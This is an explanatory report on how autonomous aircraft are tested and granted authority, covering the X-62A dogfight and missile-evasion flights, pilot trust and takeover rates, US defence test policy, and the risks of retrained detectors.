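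In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real flight computer runs the real software while a simulator supplies its inputs and responds to its commands. This can reveal delays that would not appear in desktop simulation. Suppose the separation budget allowed 0.3 seconds of delay, but the flight computer takes 0.45. At a closing speed of 50 metres per second, the aircraft ends up 7.5 metres closer to the glider than the budget allowed.

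*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) recommends bringing operators in at the prototype stage, when designers can still change what the autonomy is allowed to decide and how control passes between person and machine. The simulator used for testing can later train operators. A project that uses it for both testing and training should keep some encounters out of the training, so that pilots don't already know where the other aircraft will come from when they are tested.

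Supervised flight is most useful for checking the simulator. Suppose pilots took 8 seconds to notice a warning and take over in the simulator, but take 10 in flight when responding to a simulated glider on the display. At 70 metres per second, the warning has to come 140 metres earlier, and the simulator results underestimated how often pilots would miss a takeover.

### Dogfights in the X-62A

The best-known flights of this kind were part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), AI agents first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the agents fought a crewed F-16, starting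 with defensive manoeuvres and building up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet.

Developers reprogrammed the agents almost daily during the test periods, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that they loaded some changes while the aircraft was waiting to take off or already flying, and switched between versions of an agent in mid-air.

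The aircraft could tolerate this because the system that protected it did not change. The news outlet The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s and monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said the safety trips were why every test counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

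*Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) sets out the reasoning as a flowchart. Testers first ask whether they can predict the system's outputs from physics. If they can't, they ask whether something physical limits those outputs. If so, the system can still fly, and the testers calculate the risk from those limits. Otherwise, they must redesign the test or the system.

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how the supplier decided that an agent was ready. Agents went through simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests before supervised flight. They had to win more than 90 per cent of the fights they started with the advantage, and lose fewer than 10 per cent of those they started on the defensive. In flight, the teams would stop a fight if an aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of the other.

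These scores don't measure whether pilots would rely on the agents appropriately, but the pilots' comments led to a component requirement. Pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and suggested limiting its closing speed according to range. Engineers added the limit to its training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no figures.

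### What the X-62A flights showed about trust

Two safety pilots flew in the X-62A. Kohler reports that during the dogfights they never had to use the switch that disengages the AI, and Aerospace America, the AIAA's magazine, says they never had to take over. Neither reports how often the safety trips took control. That frequency matters more here, because a trip can end a dangerous manoeuvre before the pilot has decided to act.

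The record is also short. Even if it covered all 21 flights, all with the same software, it would be consistent with pilots needing to take over on up to 13 per cent of flights. Developers kept changing the software, so few flights tested any one version.

The flights also could not measure missed takeovers, because if no fight became unsafe, the pilots never needed to take over. They were test pilots whose job was to watch the agent, and they knew the aircraft's safety trips would protect it. They may have let the agent fly partly because they trusted those trips, and that trust would not transfer to an aircraft without them.

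James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, told Defense One that trust in the programme meant following the norms pilots learn for safe and ethical flying while still achieving the aims of the fight. TWZ reports that the agents broke none of the training rules that codify these norms. This is evidence that the agents were trustworthy, but it does not show whether pilots' reliance on them matched how trustworthy they were.

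The programme studied pilots' trust separately. Smith and Schnell's live-flight study used a simulated agent, so its result does not describe trust in the agents that fought in September 2023. Halldale reports that researchers measured and modelled pilots' trust during the programme's first phase and planned to compare it with the autonomy's capabilities next. In slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association, Taylor proposes judging those capabilities by past performance in similar situations. Because the software changed almost every day, past performance may be that of an agent no longer on the aircraft.

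### Missile evasion and live sensors

In late 2025, Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin used the X-62A for a project called Have Remy. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that the aircraft received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile and evaded it without any action by the pilot. Pilots handed control to the AI on a tablet and stood by to take over, according to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*.

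Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes how the students defined the scenario, helped shape the agents' training over billions of simulated missions, and tried the agents in an F-16 simulator before flying more than 100 test points. Engineers then recreated in simulation how the agents had behaved in flight, and could produce tested updates within hours. The students also gave feedback on software that checks whether an agent flies the real aircraft as it flew the simulated one. The software could warn testers that a simulator result no longer applies, though Lockheed Martin doesn't say how reliable it is.

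The account gives neither the share of simulated missiles evaded nor a measure of trust. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares the project with Auto GCAS, whose automatic pull-ups pilots accepted once engineers had found how early was too early. The comparison suggests that a missile-evasion system needs a similar limit on needless manoeuvres, which is missing here. A real warning receiver also gives false alarms, which the simulated test does not include, and pilots may not accept a violent turn for each one.

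The X-62A had typically relied on simulated sensor inputs, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*, but flights in April 2026 used a real sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent used an infrared sensor to track a live T-38 jet and flew 27 intercepts in eight flights. A parallel project tested an agent from another supplier, as well as enhanced rules for keeping autonomous vehicles within user-set limits, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026).

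So a flight test can still leave part of the system untested. In the glider example, a flight with simulated traffic could test the planner, flight control and the pilot's response, but the aircraft could pass every such test even if its detector had never been exposed to a glider.

### How trust varied during a flight

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, studied trust over whole flights instead of single manoeuvres. The aircraft was a light two-seater that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself, with a safety pilot aboard or supervising from the ground. It collected about 200 hours of data between 2021 and 2023, in summer and winter and in crosswinds up to the maximum its manufacturer had demonstrated.

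Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs from their own flights. They rated their trust from 0 to 1, along with a trust threshold, the level they needed to let the automation continue. In the model the researchers used, people intervene when trust falls below the threshold.

| Phase | Threshold | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Very low | Pilots sometimes took over because the automation drove too gently for them |
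| Take-off | Rises steadily | A pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch, and a sudden nose-down movement caused distrust even when it was safe |
| Cruise | Settles at a new level | Trust grew slowly as the automation flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot |
| Landing | Highest | The task was harder, with more motion and less room for error |

The pattern is plausible, but the method cannot confirm the model behind it. Participants inferred their trust partly from when they had disengaged the autopilot and where their hands had been, so it is unsurprising that low trust coincided with disengagement. They also rated some of the flights long afterward, and the tests were not designed to study trust. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and say that such models cannot yet give detailed numerical predictions.

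The observations are still useful for writing requirements. If thresholds differ this much between phases, a project should measure needless takeovers separately for each phase, since an average over a flight that is mostly cruise would hide frequent takeovers on landing. Some observations also suggest requirements for particular components. If an impatient pilot takes over during taxi, the planner's limits on acceleration and braking may need to change. To address the distrust after take-off, flight control could have a stricter limit on nose-down movement in the first seconds of the climb than safety alone requires.

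Better performance did not always bring more trust. To measure how the aircraft responded, the crew sometimes had to rock it at increasing frequencies. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were at the controls, although they knew the automation could make those movements more precisely.

### What US defence policy requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in effect from 9 December 2024, covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Testing may include the AI model by itself, but it must include how the model interacts with other components, the human-machine team and the whole system. Testers must also consider whether compressing or converting the model to fit the operational hardware has changed it, so good results on the developers' own computers are not enough.

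Test strategies must still include component measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how the project will derive others to suit the mission. Testers also keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. It must contain unfamiliar examples as well as ones that resemble the training data.

Testers must evaluate how well the crew can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it performs outside its expected range. They must also evaluate whether the crew recognises and reacts to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. This second requirement is similar to the limit on missed takeovers, but the manual gives no value for it, so each project has to choose its own.

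The manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, until test procedures for it mature. Shield AI used this method for its dogfighting agents, so the manual would not cover an aircraft like the X-62A when those agents are flying it.

Two Department of Defense guidebooks from 2025 cover the earlier, developmental tests. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that frequent updates make it harder to generalise from any one test. It therefore recommends involving testers from the start, and lists calibrated trust among the areas to test early enough to avoid costly rework. The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends repeated rounds of testing, with evidence accumulating throughout. It acknowledges that models and measures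 of human-autonomy teaming are not yet comprehensive or mature. Programmes can depart from this guidebook because it is only guidance.

### Widening authority in steps

Some of the evidence about an aircraft can only come from service, so a project that waits for complete evidence will never put the aircraft into service. Regulators can instead grant permission in steps, as they did for twin-engine airliners. US rules long required these aircraft to stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine. From 1985, regulators allowed 120 minutes, and later 180, for aircraft and airlines with good enough records.

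US rules came to require at most 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for permitted diversions of up to 120 minutes, and at most 0.02 for up to 180 minutes. If failures are independent, the chance of losing the second engine is about 1 in 10,000 during a 120-minute diversion and 0.6 in 10,000 during a 180-minute one, so the longer diversion is slightly safer.

For the glider manoeuvre, the first step might permit automatic avoidance in daylight with visibility above ten kilometres, while the pilot only watches. The next might lower the minimum visibility to five kilometres, and a third might let the pilot do other work. Before each step, the project would have to show that both takeover rates are within their limits and that the aircraft rarely gets into unsafe manoeuvres.

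The analogy is weaker for haze than for engine failure. The third hour on one engine is much like the second, so experience of shorter diversions is good evidence about longer ones. But camera images in haze differ from those in clear air, so a thousand good encounters in clear air provide little evidence about haze. The project needs evidence from the new conditions before it grants authority in them. For example, the planner could run in haze without controlling the aircraft while the pilot flies. This open-loop test would show whether the detector finds the gliders, but not how the aircraft and pilot would behave together.

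Javorsek argues for a similar sequence in military aviation. Carmakers released driver-assistance features one at a time and used human supervision to improve performance and build trust, while the Air Force was trying to reach full autonomy with one test aircraft and very few flight hours. He proposes starting with pilot-assistance features such as Auto GCAS, then converting whole squadrons to collect thousands of flight hours and measuring hours per disengagement.

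That measure would be a poor basis for widening authority, because it also improves when pilots become complacent. The project should record disengagements but base the decision on the two takeover rates.

There may also be no formal route to approval. In DARPA's 2024 video about the programme, Valpiani said there was no civil or military pathway to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems. The guidebook on autonomous systems includes task-by-task certification among its practices, which would fit permission for one manoeuvre at a time.

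### When a retrained detector scores better

Suppose the aircraft has reached the second step when the detector team delivers a retrained network that raises recall on the standard test from 90 to 93 per cent. Gliders make up 5 per cent of the aircraft in that test. The old network found 90 per cent of them, but the new one finds only 74 per cent. Overall recall still rises because the new network finds 94 per cent of powered aircraft, and 0.95 × 94 + 0.05 × 74 is 93. The detector has therefore become worse at finding gliders, which is the task for which the whole chain was specified.

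Even without this fault, the team can't assume that earlier results still apply.

| What to check again | Why a better average does not settle it | Where to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Misses by type of aircraft, condition and whole encounter | Gains on common traffic can hide losses on rare traffic, and misses may cluster differently | Recorded encounters |
| Contract with the planner: position within 20 metres, at most 0.3 seconds late | A larger network may be slower, and its position errors may lean another way | Hardware in the loop |
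| Confidence scores and prediction circles | Engineers calibrated them on the old network's errors | Encounters kept out of training |
| The monitor's missed detections and false activations | Engineers measured them on plans that resulted from the old errors | Closed-loop simulation |
| Pilots' expectations | Pilots have learned where the old network fails | Simulator with pilots |

A delay of 0.4 seconds would breach the contract no matter how accurate the positions were. The planner team would have to agree to keep 5 metres farther away, or the detector team would have to make the network faster.

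The first check can take little work. If the project has recordings of 15,000 independent encounters, engineers can run both networks on all of them and examine only those where the results differ. But a team that repeats this for every version will gradually tune the network to those recordings. The defence manual addresses part of this problem by keeping the independent data from developers and letting that data set grow. It also requires test plans to state how often developers retrain a model and which tests must follow. For systems already in service, programme managers must define in advance what triggers a new test.

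Pilots' expectations are the easiest item to overlook, because no component specification includes them. Suppose that with the old network, 20 manoeuvres in 1,000 become unsafe, 18 of them in haze. Pilots have learned to expect most unsafe manoeuvres in haze, so they watch closely there and catch 95 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent in clear air. On average they miss 0.9 in haze and 1.0 in clear air, a total of 1.9 of the 20, or 9.5 per cent, which is just within the limit.

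Now suppose a different retrained network halves the number of unsafe manoeuvres to 10, with two in haze and eight in clear air against dark hills. If pilots keep their old habits, they miss 0.1 in haze and 4.0 in clear air, or 4.1 in total. The missed-takeover rate rises to 41 per cent, and more than twice as many manoeuvres end too close to a glider, even though the network is better and every other component still meets its specification. Needless takeovers may also rise, because pilots will keep intervening in haze that the network now handles well.

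Pilots may eventually adjust, but the anchoring that Scielzo and Lin found suggests they may be slow to do so. The project should therefore tell pilots how the failures have changed, let them practise the new ones in the simulator, and measure both takeover rates again before installing the update. If training raises their catch rate to 90 per cent everywhere, they will miss one unsafe manoeuvre in every 1,000 flown and the new network will be clearly better, but the old one is safer until then.
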